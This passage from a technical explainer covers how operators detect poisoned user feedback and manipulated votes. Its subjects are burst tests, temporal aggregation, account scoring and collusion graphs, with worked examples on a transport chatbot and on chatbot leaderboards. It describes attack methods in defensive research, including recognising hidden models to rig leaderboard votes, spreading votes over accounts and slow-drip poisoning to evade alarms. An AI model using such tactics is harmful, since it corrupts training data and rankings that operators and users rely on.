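| Alarm level | Average days to detect five extra votes a day | Malicious votes by then | False alarms a day, 100,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 40 | 116 |
| 30 | 12 | 60 | 9 |
| 40 | 16 | 80 | Less than 1 |

These estimates are optimistic because the approximation treats daily counts as normally distributed. Real counts have more very high days than a normal distribution predicts, and they vary with weekends, weather and news. If the standard deviation is 6 instead of 4.47, an alarm level of 20 produces a false alarm on each target about every 109 days, or about 920 a day across all targets. An operator should set the alarm level by running the test on old data.

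An attacker can cast more malicious votes before the alarm goes off by adding fewer each day. With two extra votes a day, the average count of 22 stays below the reference value, so the alarm goes off only after a chance run of busy days. By the same approximation, this takes about 45 days, during which the attacker casts about 90 votes. With one extra vote a day, it takes about 150 days. The 20 honest votes a day on this target would probably outweigh a single false one, but a target with few honest votes lacks that protection.

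If the operator recalculates the expected rate from last month's votes, an attack that has lasted a month becomes part of the normal rate, and the test can miss it. The operator should therefore also compare the current rate with the one from a year ago, as with an outlier detector's centre.

### Honest bursts

Most bursts probably have innocent causes, as Valve found on Steam, its online games shop. Valve was concerned about review bombing, in which many players post reviews in a short time to lower a game's score. It announced a new way of handling this in March 2019 (TechRaptor, *Valve Updates Steam Review Policy to Defuse Review Bombing*, 2019). Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reprinted the full statement.

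Valve uses a tool that checks every game on Steam for unusual review activity in close to real time. The tool does not identify the cause, but alerts a team of employees, who investigate. Valve ran the tool on Steam's entire review history and found many causes of unusual activity, only a small number of which were off-topic review bombs. An operator who automatically discarded every burst would therefore lose a lot of honest feedback.

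Valve calls a review bomb off-topic if its subject has little to do with whether future buyers will be happy with the game. After long debates, it decided to include protests about copy protection and licence terms. Those players may be sincere, but Valve excludes their reviews because they do not measure what the score is supposed to measure. An operator training a model on votes may have to make the same decision.

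Steamworks' *User Reviews*, Valve's documentation for developers, treats a burst of complaints about a new bug differently. It advises the developer to fix the bug and wait for the anger to pass, and says these surges always subside after a few days. Valve also counts a review towards the score only if the account bought the game on Steam and has played it, which makes each false review more expensive.

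When Valve confirms an off-topic review bomb, it leaves every review from that period out of the game's score, because reading them all would take too long. The reviews stay on the site, and users can choose a score that includes them. Valve had handled 44 review bombs this way by early February 2020, according to The Next Web (2020). If a game normally gets 50 reviews a day, excluding five days also removes about 250 ordinary reviews. That may be acceptable for a popular game. But if an operator always excludes such periods, a dishonest seller could stage an obvious attack on its own product to hide genuine complaints from the same period.

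An operator can often narrow down the cause of a burst by looking at other parts of the log:

| Possible cause | What the operator might see |
|---|---|
| Launch or home-page placement | Showings rise together with votes |
| News | Votes also rise on related targets, and any change in the answer lasts |
| School group | Votes on many targets within an hour or two, with the usual share of mistakes |
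| Protest | One label dominates, often on several products from the same company, and the surge fades within days |
| Attack on one target | One label dominates on a single target, and users reach it by an unusual route |

None of these signs is conclusive, because an attacker can, for example, disguise an attack by voting on related targets. A school group can also do real harm, like the badly behaved visitors in Galinkin's museum simulation. The operator can learn more by checking whether the same accounts act together elsewhere.

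The operator can also hold the disputed votes for one retraining cycle before deciding whether to use them. If bus 14 starts running on Sundays in April, passengers will keep voting for the new answer in May, whereas votes for a false answer usually stop when the attack ends. But the assistant keeps giving the old answer during that cycle, so checking the timetable is better where staff can do it.

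### Limiting the influence of any one period

Attackers can create accounts and votes cheaply, but they cannot backdate them, because the operator's own computers record the time. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, built a defence on this. They measure an attack by its timing instead of its number of false records:

- earliness = end of data collection − first poisoned period + 1
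- duration = last poisoned period − first poisoned period + 1

If an operator collects data until the end of December and an attacker casts false votes in September and October, the attack has an earliness of four months and a duration of two months.

Temporal aggregation defends against poisoning by training a separate model on the data from each period. To answer a question, the operator runs the latest k models and returns the most common answer. Each model can instead be trained on n consecutive periods. An attack lasting τ periods can then influence at most τ + n − 1 models, however many false votes it contains.

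Suppose the transport assistant uses 24 monthly models, each trained on one month's votes. Asked whether bus 14 runs on Sundays, 18 answer no and six answer yes. An attack lasting five months can change at most five models. In the worst case all five switch from no to yes, and no still wins by 13 to 11. An attack lasting six months could produce a tie. In general, the answer is safe if

A > B + m,

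where m is the number of models the attack can influence, and A and B are the numbers of other models that give the current answer and a rival answer. This has to hold for every rival answer and every possible starting date. If each model learns from three months of votes, an attack lasting four months can already influence six models.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines published between 2012 and 2017. The models, trained only on headlines from earlier months, assigned each headline to one of 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, a sizeable share of the answers were correct and provably safe from attacks that had begun as much as 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. The researchers calculated these limits from the models' votes on clean data rather than by carrying out attacks, so the limits hold for any attack that fits the timing assumptions.

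The guarantee works well with CUSUM. If the operator detects an attack after eight days and stops it, the attack influences only one or two monthly models. An attacker who adds one vote a day may continue for five months, but may still not influence enough models to change the answer.

Attacks without a time limit are a harder problem. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) examines models that learn one task after another and proves that no defence can guarantee convergence if an attacker can corrupt a constant share of the tasks with no limit on the damage to each. The paper proposes checking tasks against each other when attacks are rare but can be any size, and making the model less sensitive to attacks when they are frequent but limited in size.

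Temporal aggregation also makes a model slower to learn about real changes. Wang and Feizi measured how much fresh data matters by training single models on the latest month or the latest year:

| Headlines | Accuracy, latest month | Accuracy, latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.1% | 53.2% |
| World news | 59.0% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 57.3% |

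Older headlines helped with travel and college but badly hurt accuracy on world news, and neither effect is visible in the overall figures. Wang and Feizi found that combining more monthly models reduced overall accuracy only slightly, but accuracy on a fast-changing subject could fall much more.

Running many models can also take a lot of computation. The researchers limited this by processing every headline with the same fixed language model and training only a small classifier each month. An operator whose chatbot learns from votes might have to run 24 versions of the chatbot, and would also have to group their written answers into claims before counting them.

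The transport assistant's protection would also make it keep giving outdated answers for longer. If bus 14 starts running on Sundays in April, each new monthly model learns the new timetable, but the older models outvote the new ones for about a year. With only five monthly models, the assistant would learn the change in three months, but an attacker who kept poisoning the feedback for three months could also change its answer.

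## Flagging individual accounts

A timing check covers one target at a time, so it can miss an attacker who adds a few votes to each of many targets. Those votes may still look odd in the history of the account that cast them. An account check scores each account's history and flags accounts whose votes are too unusual or too often wrong.

### Scoring an account's history

One of the oldest scores for recommenders is Rating Deviation from Mean Agreement (RDMA), which Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed in 2005. For an account u that has rated N films, it is

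RDMA(u) = (1/N) Σ |r(u, i) − avg(i)| / n(i),

where r(u, i) is the account's rating of film i, avg(i) is the film's average rating and n(i) is the number of ratings it has. Dividing by n(i) gives more weight to rarely rated films, whose averages are the easiest to change.

Suppose a malicious account and an honest viewer have rated the same three films:

| Film | Average | Number of ratings | Malicious account | Honest viewer |
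|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 4.0 | 1,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Comedy | 3.5 | 500 | 4 | 5 |
| Documentary | 2.5 | 20 | 5 | 3 |

The honest viewer's ratings differ from other people's by 1.3 stars on average, compared with 1.0 for the malicious account. But the malicious account has a higher RDMA because its large deviation is on the documentary, which has only 20 ratings. Its RDMA is (0/1,000 + 0.5/500 + 2.5/20)/3, or 0.042, while the honest viewer's is 0.010.

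The same weighting penalises people who like obscure films. A viewer who rated three films that have ten ratings each, and was one star from the average each time, has an RDMA of 0.1, more than twice that of the malicious account.

Attackers can also lower their scores. If the malicious account rates 27 very popular films close to their averages, its RDMA falls to about 0.004. A large attack also lowers the scores of the accounts involved. If 40 such accounts give the documentary five stars, its average rises to 4.17 and its number of ratings to 60. Each malicious account then scores 0.005, lower than the honest viewer's 0.008. The operator can prevent this by using averages from before the suspicious ratings arrived.

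A second score is the average correlation between an account's ratings and those of its k nearest neighbours, the accounts whose ratings correlate most strongly with its own. It can expose fake accounts because attackers often build their rating histories by a simple rule. *Advancing Recommender Systems by Mitigating Shilling Attacks* (Chichani, Golwala et al., 2018) describes four such rules. In a random attack, the fake account gives randomly chosen films the site-wide average rating. In an average attack, it gives each film its own average rating, which keeps the account's RDMA low. A bandwagon attack adds high ratings for popular films, and a segment attack adds high ratings for films similar to the target.

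Chichani and colleagues flag an account if it has a correlation of at least 0.95 with more than a set number of other accounts. In their tests on 943 genuine accounts, they set this threshold at 10 per cent of the genuine accounts, or about 94. Their smallest attacks used fake accounts equal to 5 per cent of the genuine ones, or about 47, too few to reach the threshold by resembling one another. They argue that an attack smaller than the threshold will not affect the recommender. That is hard to accept for an attack on one rarely rated film. The threshold also grows with the site, and would be 100,000 on a site with a million accounts.

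Correlations also mislead when two accounts have rated few of the same films. If the operator compares two viewers using only the two films both have rated, the correlation is always 1 or −1, unless either viewer gave both films the same rating. The operator should therefore ignore pairs of accounts that share only a few films.

The number and spacing of an account's ratings can show whether a person or a program produced them. One measure of spacing is the standard deviation of the gaps between ratings divided by the average gap. Gaps of 58, 60 and 62 seconds give 0.03, while gaps of 10, 45 and 300 seconds give 1.1. Very regular ratings suggest a program, although its author can easily add random delays. Many ratings in one evening are weaker evidence, because many honest viewers rate dozens of films when they join a site.

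More elaborate attacks don't follow fixed recipes. In *RecAD*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) review attacks that train a neural network to produce fake histories resembling those of real users. They also warn that studies of attacks and defences use different datasets and settings, so comparisons between them are unfair. A high published detection rate against random or average attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who has copied real histories.

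### Estimating reliability and the truth together

A film rating has no correct answer, so the scores above measure only how unusual an account is. On the transport assistant, the operator can estimate how often each account is right. If it knew the right answers, it could count each account's mistakes, and if it knew which accounts were reliable, it could work out the right answers. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates both the right answers and each account's reliability by alternating between the two.

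Suppose five accounts vote on whether five of the assistant's answers are correct. All five answers are correct, but the operator doesn't know that.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

In a simple version of the method, the operator treats each answer's share of "yes" votes as the probability that the answer is correct. This gives 60, 80, 80, 60 and 40 per cent. The operator then estimates each account's accuracy as the average probability of the options the account chose. For account A, which always voted "yes", that is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/5, or 64 per cent.

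Next the operator recalculates the answers, giving reliable accounts more weight. Each account with accuracy a has the weight a/(1 − a). The odds that an answer is correct are the product of the weights of the accounts that voted "yes", divided by the product of the weights of those that voted "no". For answer 5, the odds are

(1.78 × 1.78) / (2.13 × 0.92 × 0.92) = 1.75,

which is a probability of 64 per cent. The operator uses the new probabilities to estimate the accuracies again, and continues until the numbers stop changing.

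| Round | Probability that answer 5 is correct | Accuracy of A and C | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 64% | 68% | 48% |
| 2 | 64% | 83% | 78% | 32% |
| 3 | 97% | 99% | 80% | 21% |

Most of the accounts rejected answer 5, but the method accepts it because D and E usually disagree with the others on other answers. The full version estimates separate error rates for correct and incorrect answers, so it can detect an account that likes everything, whose error rate is zero on correct answers and 100% on incorrect ones.

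But the votes would be the same if all five answers were wrong and A, B and C were the attackers. The method reaches the first explanation only because it starts from the majority. If attackers cast most of the votes on most questions, it will rate them as reliable and the honest accounts as malicious. The operator can prevent this by fixing the probabilities of some answers that staff have verified.

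The method also treats a vote from an account with accuracy below 50 per cent as evidence for the opposite answer. An attacker could exploit this by deliberately building a bad record and then voting for the correct answer on the real target. Giving such accounts no weight is safer. Finally, the method assumes that accounts make mistakes independently, which is not true of accounts that act together.

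### Testing accounts against verified answers

With enough verified answers, an operator can test accounts directly. Suppose an account has cast ten votes on verified answers. As in Galinkin's museum simulation, honest accounts are wrong 18 per cent of the time and malicious ones 82 per cent. If votes are independent, the chance that an account with error rate e makes exactly k mistakes is

P(k) = C(10, k) eᵏ (1 − e)^(10 − k),

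where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of ten. Adding up the chances for six or more mistakes gives 97.9 per cent for a malicious account and 0.37 per cent for an honest one.

If 10 per cent of accounts are malicious, 97 per cent of those flagged at six mistakes in ten will be malicious. If only 0.5 per cent are malicious, that share falls to 57 per cent. The threshold is still a much better test than a single contradictory vote, because honest people seldom make that many mistakes.

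The test needs a history, however, and a new account has none. The odds that an account is malicious are

m/(1 − m) × (0.82/0.18)^(wrong votes − right votes),

where m is the malicious share of accounts. With m at 10 per cent, one wrong vote raises the probability that a new account is malicious only to 34 per cent. Two wrong votes raise it to 70 per cent and three to 91 per cent. An attacker can therefore defeat the test by casting ten false votes from ten new accounts instead of one. If the operator flagged every account whose only vote was wrong, it would flag 18 per cent of honest accounts with one vote.

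An attacker with a single target may not need new accounts. Suppose an account votes on ten verified answers, lying about one and judging the other nine as accurately as an honest passenger would. It has only a 1.2 per cent chance of making six mistakes. If staff have not verified the answer it lies about, the account looks no different from an honest one.

Many honest accounts will never complete the test either. If one vote in 20 concerns a verified answer, an account needs about 200 votes to collect ten results. A tourist won't cast that many, though a regular commuter might eventually.

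### Manipulated chatbot leaderboards

Public chatbot leaderboards provide some of the best recent evidence on account checks. On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. Rigging the votes closely resembles poisoning feedback, except that it changes the models' ranks without retraining the models.

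The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score ξ and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

P(A beats B) = e^ξA / (e^ξA + e^ξB).

The leaderboard site chooses the model scores that best fit all the votes. To promote a model, an attacker has to recognise its answers even though the site hides its name. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple classifiers on the words in each answer and recognised most of the models they tested more than 95 per cent of the time. They then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million real votes.

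Moving one of the top five models up or down one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127, while moving a model up four places from 129th took only 381. The attacker voted only when the target seemed to be one of the two models shown, which was rare, so it had to submit 206,000 prompts to cast the 3,127 votes, or about 66 per vote. An account that submits so many prompts but rarely votes should be easy to notice.

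Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack. Chatbot Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank, for example by lowering the score of a close rival. With 20,000 new votes, attackers who voted only on the target raised it by about four places on average, while those who used every comparison raised it by about ten.

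A simple version of this attack works too. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues had the attacker vote for the target whenever it appeared and otherwise for the weaker model. In a dataset of about 100,000 votes, up to 10,000 added votes raised some models by as many as 15 places. A rise of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes. The votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset's size, so LMArena's main text leaderboard, with more than five million votes, should be much harder to manipulate.

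### How well account checks work on leaderboards

Chatbot Arena's own developers proposed a check based on how often an account casts unlikely votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, compare each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. If a vote is 1 for the second model and 0 for the first, its score is

p = (1 + number of earlier votes at least as high) / (1 + number of earlier votes).

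Suppose that 90 of 99 earlier voters preferred the first model. A new vote for the second has a p of (1 + 9)/(1 + 99), or 0.1. After j votes, the operator calculates

M = −2 Σ ln p

and flags the account if M exceeds a limit that honest voters would seldom reach. At one of the settings in the paper, the limit after ten votes is 35. Each unlikely vote in this example adds 4.6, so an account would have to cast eight of them in ten votes. The developers apply the test at five random points in an account's first 100 votes, so that attackers can't prepare for it.

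This formula always gives a vote for the first model a p of 1, even if nearly everyone prefers the second. An operator who adopts the test should therefore check for surprising votes in both directions.

The developers tried the test on 25 accounts that had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal ones. It flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second, a recall of 52 per cent and a false-positive rate of 4 per cent. The paper's figure of 90 per cent "true positive" appears to be the precision, 13 out of 14. If only 0.5 per cent of accounts were malicious, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 6 per cent. With so few normal accounts in the sample, the actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20 per cent. Accounts that type repetitive or meaningless prompts are also probably easier to catch than a careful attacker.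 *SciArena* (2025) nevertheless adopts the same test for a platform that compares answers about scientific literature.

Huang and colleagues proposed a related test. The operator calculates how probable an account's series of votes would be if it came from an honest user, then simulates many honest series. It flags the account if fewer than 1 per cent of the simulated series are at least as improbable. This should limit the false-positive rate to about 1 per cent if the simulation describes honest users well, but it may not do so for people with minority tastes.

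The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target model was absent. It missed those who voted for whichever model ranked higher on the public leaderboard, because their votes looked normal. Huang and colleagues propose publishing slightly altered rankings, so that attackers who copy them make recognisable mistakes. Altering the rankings more makes these attackers easier to detect but makes the leaderboard less accurate for everyone.

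Min and colleagues tried the same test on their own attack. The test worked well at first, but when the attacker cast about 20 per cent of its votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20 per cent, while the attack lost less than 15 per cent of its effect. A simple rule worked better against attackers who always abstained when the target was absent. Discarding the next 200 votes from any account that had repeated the same choice 100 times removed about 80 per cent of the attack's effect. An attacker who knows the rule can avoid it by occasionally making a different choice.

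Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for accounts whose votes always help the same model, since honest votes should help some models and hurt others. They concede that this is difficult if the attacker uses many accounts or manipulates only some of the votes. The transport assistant has a similar problem, because an account that lies only about bus 14 may have an ordinary record on everything else.

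### What an attacker pays for accounts

Since attackers can avoid account checks by spreading their votes, an operator may try to make that expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of a leaderboard attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of recognising the target,

where N is the number of prompts and votes, m is the most that one account can submit, and the brackets mean rounding up. Without any defences, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing. The attacker pays mainly to train the classifier, at most $440 in their experiments.

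If the site allows each account 100 prompts, the attack that needed 206,000 prompts requires 2,060 accounts. At hypothetical prices of ten cents to a dollar each, these accounts would cost $206 to $2,060. The film site is far cheaper to attack because the attacker doesn't have to recognise anything. Forty accounts for 40 false ratings would cost $4 to $40 at the same prices.

Huang and colleagues also suggest rejecting prompts that somebody has used before. If the attacker had to train a new classifier for each prompt, at $2.20 each, 206,000 prompts would cost about $450,000. That estimate is probably much too high, because Min and colleagues' classifier also recognised models from their answers to prompts it had not been trained on.

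In *Attacks against machine learning*, which describes practice at Google, Bursztein (2018) writes that limits on each account have the side effect of encouraging attackers to create fake accounts and use other people's hacked computers. Bursztein considers the widespread use of such limits a major reason why forums that sell accounts and internet addresses are so active. Some of the demand comes from people who attack user feedback. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, Gmail faced at least four large campaigns in which spammers reported spam as legitimate mail to mislead its filter.

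An operator should judge a limit by the market price of accounts that meet its requirements. Attackers may be able to buy accounts cheaply and in large numbers if a site requires only an email address. Accounts will probably cost more if the site requires a phone number and a year of normal use.

### Identity checks, waiting periods and caps

Huang and colleagues consider requiring a login tied to an email address, phone number or social media profile the most effective way to raise the price of an account. Most honest people already have one of these, but an attacker needs many. But the protection depends on how hard the login is to obtain. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) points out that the Hugging Face account required by the Open LLM Leaderboard is easy to create.

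A login also drives away some honest voters and may change how the rest behave, since they are no longer anonymous. Suppose a target receives 60 honest votes and 40 false ones. If a phone check halves the honest votes and the attacker buys 40 verified accounts, the share of false votes rises from 40 to 57 per cent. This is a particular concern for a transport company, because few passengers will give a phone number just to press "dislike".

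A waiting period is less intrusive. The operator can let new accounts vote but leave their votes out of training for, say, 30 days. This stops an attacker from creating 40 accounts and using them the same evening, and it gives the operator time to collect more evidence about each one. But a patient attacker can create the accounts a month early or buy old ones. The wait also delays feedback from honest newcomers. If a fifth of all votes come from accounts less than 30 days old, the assistant learns from those votes a month late, which may be too late for votes about a temporary timetable to be useful. An operator can shorten the wait for accounts that do well on verified answers, but that gives attackers a reason to vote honestly until they need the account.

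Caps limit the damage that one account can do even if nobody detects it. Bursztein recommends limiting the number of training examples from each user or giving each further example less weight. For instance, if each vote counts 80 per cent as much as the one before, the total influence of an account can never exceed

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 votes.

Capping the number of votes per account discards more honest votes when a few honest users cast most of them. Suppose 900 occasional users cast two votes each and 100 regular users cast 82 each. A cap of ten votes per account would keep only 2,800 of these 10,000 votes, a loss of 72 per cent. An attacker who wants to cast 40 votes would only need four accounts instead of one. Huang and colleagues suggest setting such limits at a percentile of normal activity, such as the median, but a limit at the median would restrict up to half of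 honest users.

A cap on each target is usually better. If the operator counts only one vote per account on each target, a regular passenger can still give feedback on hundreds of routes, while an attacker needs 40 accounts to cast 40 votes about bus 14. When the assistant's answer changes, the operator can replace the account's old vote with its new one. The cap works only if the operator correctly groups differently worded questions by target.

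## Flagging accounts that act together

An attacker who spreads forty false ratings over forty accounts leaves each account with a nearly clean record. But the accounts have all rated film 812, and if the seller uses them again, they will share other films too. Security researchers call it collusion when several accounts work towards one goal, whether one person controls them all (Sybil accounts) or many people cooperate. To detect it, an operator looks for accounts that share more targets, labels and times than independent users would.

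### Linking accounts through their targets

The operator can treat the log as a graph, with a point for each account, a point for each target and a line for each feedback record. It then links two accounts whenever they gave the same target the same label at nearly the same time. Here are four invented accounts from the film site:

| Account | Film 812 | Film 90 | Film 377 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 stars, Monday 20:02 | 5 stars, Tuesday 21:10 | 5 stars, Thursday 19:31 |
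| B | 5 stars, Monday 20:05 | 5 stars, Tuesday 21:14 | 5 stars, Thursday 19:30 |
| C | 5 stars, Monday 20:09 | 5 stars, Tuesday 21:11 | 5 stars, Thursday 19:40 |
| D | 5 stars, Monday 20:30 | Not rated | 2 stars, Saturday 15:12 |

Accounts A, B and C match on all three films if the operator counts ratings within an hour of each other as a match. D matches them only on film 812, so a rule that requires two matches drops D and keeps the other three as a group.

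A site with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs of accounts, but the operator only needs to compare accounts that rated the same film at about the same time. If 40 accounts rate a film within an hour, they form 780 pairs.

This depends on accounts sharing targets, and they may not when users write their own questions. *Detecting Collusive Spamming Activities in Community Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studied paid workers who promoted products on question-and-answer sites. Each worker had created about 90 accounts on average, and one had created as many as 11,000. The workers could invent any number of questions, so no common item connected their posts. The study instead linked posts that had similar text and appeared within a short time. The same problem would arise for the transport assistant if every wording of the bus 14 question counted as a separate target.

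### How much accounts overlap by chance

Suppose two independent accounts each rate 20 of 10,000 equally popular films. The chance that they share exactly k films is

P(k) = C(20, k) C(9,980, 20 − k) / C(10,000, 20),

where C(n, k) counts combinations, as before. Adding up the chances for five or more gives about 3 in 10 billion. That sounds like proof of collusion, but among the 500 billion pairs on a site with a million accounts, about 140 will share five or more films by chance.

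Real films are not equally popular, so accounts overlap by chance far more often. Suppose each account chooses ten of its 20 films from the 100 most popular and the other ten from the remaining 9,900. The chance that two accounts share five or more films rises to about 1 in 1,300, and about 375 million pairs share that many. A seller's forty accounts form only 780 pairs, so the operator could not find them by overlap alone.

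Members of fan communities have even more rated items in common. If 1,000 fans of horror films each rate 15 of the same 30 films, almost 99 per cent of pairs of fans will have rated at least five of the same films. They may also give similar ratings because they like the same things.

An operator can give a shared film less weight if many people have rated it. If a share p of accounts has rated a film, two independent accounts both rate it with probability p², so the film can add −2 ln p to the pair's score. A film that half of all accounts have rated adds 1.4, while one that only 1 in 10,000 have rated adds 18. However, this also raises the scores of pairs of people who like the same obscure films.

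Timing helps more. If people rate films at random times during a year, hardly any of the 375 million pairs will have rated five shared films within a day of each other. But many viewers rate a film soon after its release, and if half of each film's ratings arrive in its first week, more than 600 pairs will pass the same test by chance. Similarly, when the 8:10 bus is late, dozens of regular commuters may ask the transport assistant about it within minutes and dislike the same wrong answer, and they may do so again the next week.

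### Searching an app store for dense groups

Since matching pairs are so common, detectors look for large groups in which nearly every account shares several targets. CopyCatch, which Beutel and colleagues published in 2013, searched for such "lockstep" behaviour among accounts that liked Facebook pages. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *You Can Promote, But You Can’t Hide*, used a similar idea to find apps whose developers had bought ratings in Apple's App Store. Their search works as follows:

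1. Start with any app that has at least 100 raters but isn't among the most popular, and collect up to 3,000 of its latest raters.
2. List the other apps that these accounts have rated, and drop those that only a few of them share.
3. Find every maximal biclique. This is a set of accounts and apps in which every account has rated every app, and which has no room for another account or app.
4. Keep a biclique if it contains at least 100 accounts and two apps, and if the accounts rated each app within eight weeks. For each app, count only ratings of the same version and the same kind (positive or negative) from unusually busy weeks.
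5. Give the group a suspicion score. If it exceeds 0.25, repeat the search from each of the group's apps.

A group's score depends first on its size, the number of accounts times the number of apps. A group smaller than 300 scores 0 and one larger than 600 scores 1. Between those limits, the group's score is the average of its apps' scores.

To score an app, the method calculates a ratio for each week,

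r = (ratings of 4 or 5 stars + 1) / (ratings of 1 or 2 stars + 1).

If r in the suspicious weeks is more than ten times the app's average, the app scores 1. For example, a week with 59 positive and 2 negative ratings has an r of 20, which is 12.5 times an average of 1.6. Otherwise, the app's score is the correlation between its weekly number of raters and its weekly average rating. This correlation should be near zero for an app with genuine ratings, but bought ratings raise both numbers at the same time.

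Suppose 150 accounts gave five stars to the same three apps in the same two weeks. The group's size is 450, so its score is the average of the apps' scores. If these are 1, 0.4 and 0.1, the group scores 0.5 and the method flags it. The method also raises the two lower app scores to 0.5, so that evidence against one app counts against the others. Finally, it joins flagged groups into one community if they share at least two apps and 50 accounts.

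Xie and colleagues ran the search on Apple's Chinese store in July 2013. In 33 hours it examined 2,188 apps and about 1.6 million reviewers, and flagged 108 apps and 17,621 reviewers. Downloading reviews took most of that time. The analysis took about 0.17 seconds per community, which suggests that Apple could have checked 1.5 million apps in about 70 hours.

The researchers confirmed 104 of the 108 flagged apps and so report a precision of 96.3 per cent, but they had no record of which apps had bought ratings. Apple did not reply to their request for help, and three students who read the reviews could not tell, so the researchers looked for further signs of collusion. In 51 of the flagged apps, many reviewers had nearly consecutive account numbers, and in 38, many had identical review histories. One set of 171 reviewers had rated the same five apps and nothing else. Both signs are strong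 evidence, and neither appeared in 108 comparison apps. The most common sign, found in 83 flagged apps, was that most reviews had arrived within a few weeks. This is much weaker evidence, because the search had selected apps with bursts of ratings. Five of the comparison apps showed it too. The researchers could not measure recall, because nobody knew how many manipulated apps the search had missed.

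Xie and colleagues designed the search to catch commercial campaigns with more than about 100 reviews, so their settings would miss the forty accounts that rated film 812. An operator could lower the minimum group size to 30, but would then flag more fans and commuters.

An attacker can also avoid forming a dense group. Xie and colleagues discuss spreading ratings over more than eight weeks, never using an account twice, and shuffling accounts between targets. Suppose a seller owns 400 accounts and picks 40 at random for each film. Any two films will share only about four of the seller's accounts. But the seller pays for ten times as many accounts as if they had reused the same 40, and a longer search may still connect the accounts through many films.

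### Starting from distorted ratings

Xie and colleagues found groups of accounts and then checked what had happened to the apps' ratings. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reverses this order. Its method measures how distorted a target's ratings are before using any account names, so an account's reputation can't influence the decision about whether something odd has happened.

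For each target and period t, the method compares the distribution of the new ratings, H, with a reference distribution from the target's past. It uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, which is the average number of stars by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Honest ratings never match the reference exactly, so the method subtracts b(n), the average distance for n honest ratings drawn from the reference:

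d(t) = W₁(H, reference) − b(n).

Only then does it look at the accounts. If account u contributed a(u, t) ratings in period t, its score is

S(u) = Σ a(u, t) d(t).

Suppose film 812's past ratings are spread evenly from one star to five. One day it receives 20 honest ratings with the same spread and 40 false five-star ratings. The distance between that day's ratings and the reference is 1.33 stars. Sixty honest ratings would differ from the reference by about 0.18 stars on average, and subtracting this gives a d of 1.15. All 60 accounts receive that score, including the 20 honest ones. An account that takes part in eight such attacks has a total score of about 9.2. An honest viewer who rated one manipulated film and seven ordinary ones has a total of about 1.15, because the ordinary films add roughly zero on average.

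The method therefore relies on attackers encountering distorted ratings more often than honest users do. In a simulation with equally active attackers and honest accounts, the score separated the two groups perfectly when the campaign ran 20 per cent of the time. When the campaign ran 90 per cent of the time, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.742. When it never stopped, honest accounts encountered it as often as attackers did, and the ROC-AUC was 0.507, no better than guessing.

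Guo and colleagues then added fake accounts to real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. For each product, they used the earliest 120 reviews as the reference, chose a later block of 30, and raised six lower ratings in it to five stars. They measured how much this increased the block's distance from the reference. Next, they kept the false ratings the same and varied only the number of accounts that supplied them, so that each account took part in one to 16 attacks. They compared these accounts with real reviewers from the same blocks, though nobody had verified that those reviewers were honest.

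Because the planted accounts were unusually active, a simple count of each account's ratings could also expose them. The researchers removed that clue by giving each planted account a "clean twin". The twin reviewed the same products at the same times and in the same positions, but in a copy of the data without the attack.

| Comparison | Attacks per account | ROC-AUC of the distortion score | ROC-AUC of the number of ratings |
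|---|---|---|---|
| Real reviewers | 1 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| Real reviewers | 2 | 0.562 | 0.998 |
| Real reviewers | 4 | 0.626 | 1.000 |
| Real reviewers | 8 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| Real reviewers | 16 | 0.797 | 1.000 |
| Clean twins | 8 | 0.744 | 0.500 |
| Clean twins, average rating unchanged | 8 | 0.909 | 0.500 |

The last row comes from an attack that made ratings more extreme without changing their average, for instance by turning two three-star ratings into a one-star and a five-star rating. A check on the average cannot detect this. Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, did even better than W₁, with a ROC-AUC of 0.967.

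The twins show that the distortion score contains information that activity does not, but they don't show how well the method would work on a real site, where the operator has no clean copy of the data. Product ratings also drift without manipulation. On later Amazon reviews that the researchers had not altered, the method found an average distortion of about 0.10 stars after correcting for chance, and this would count against honest reviewers.

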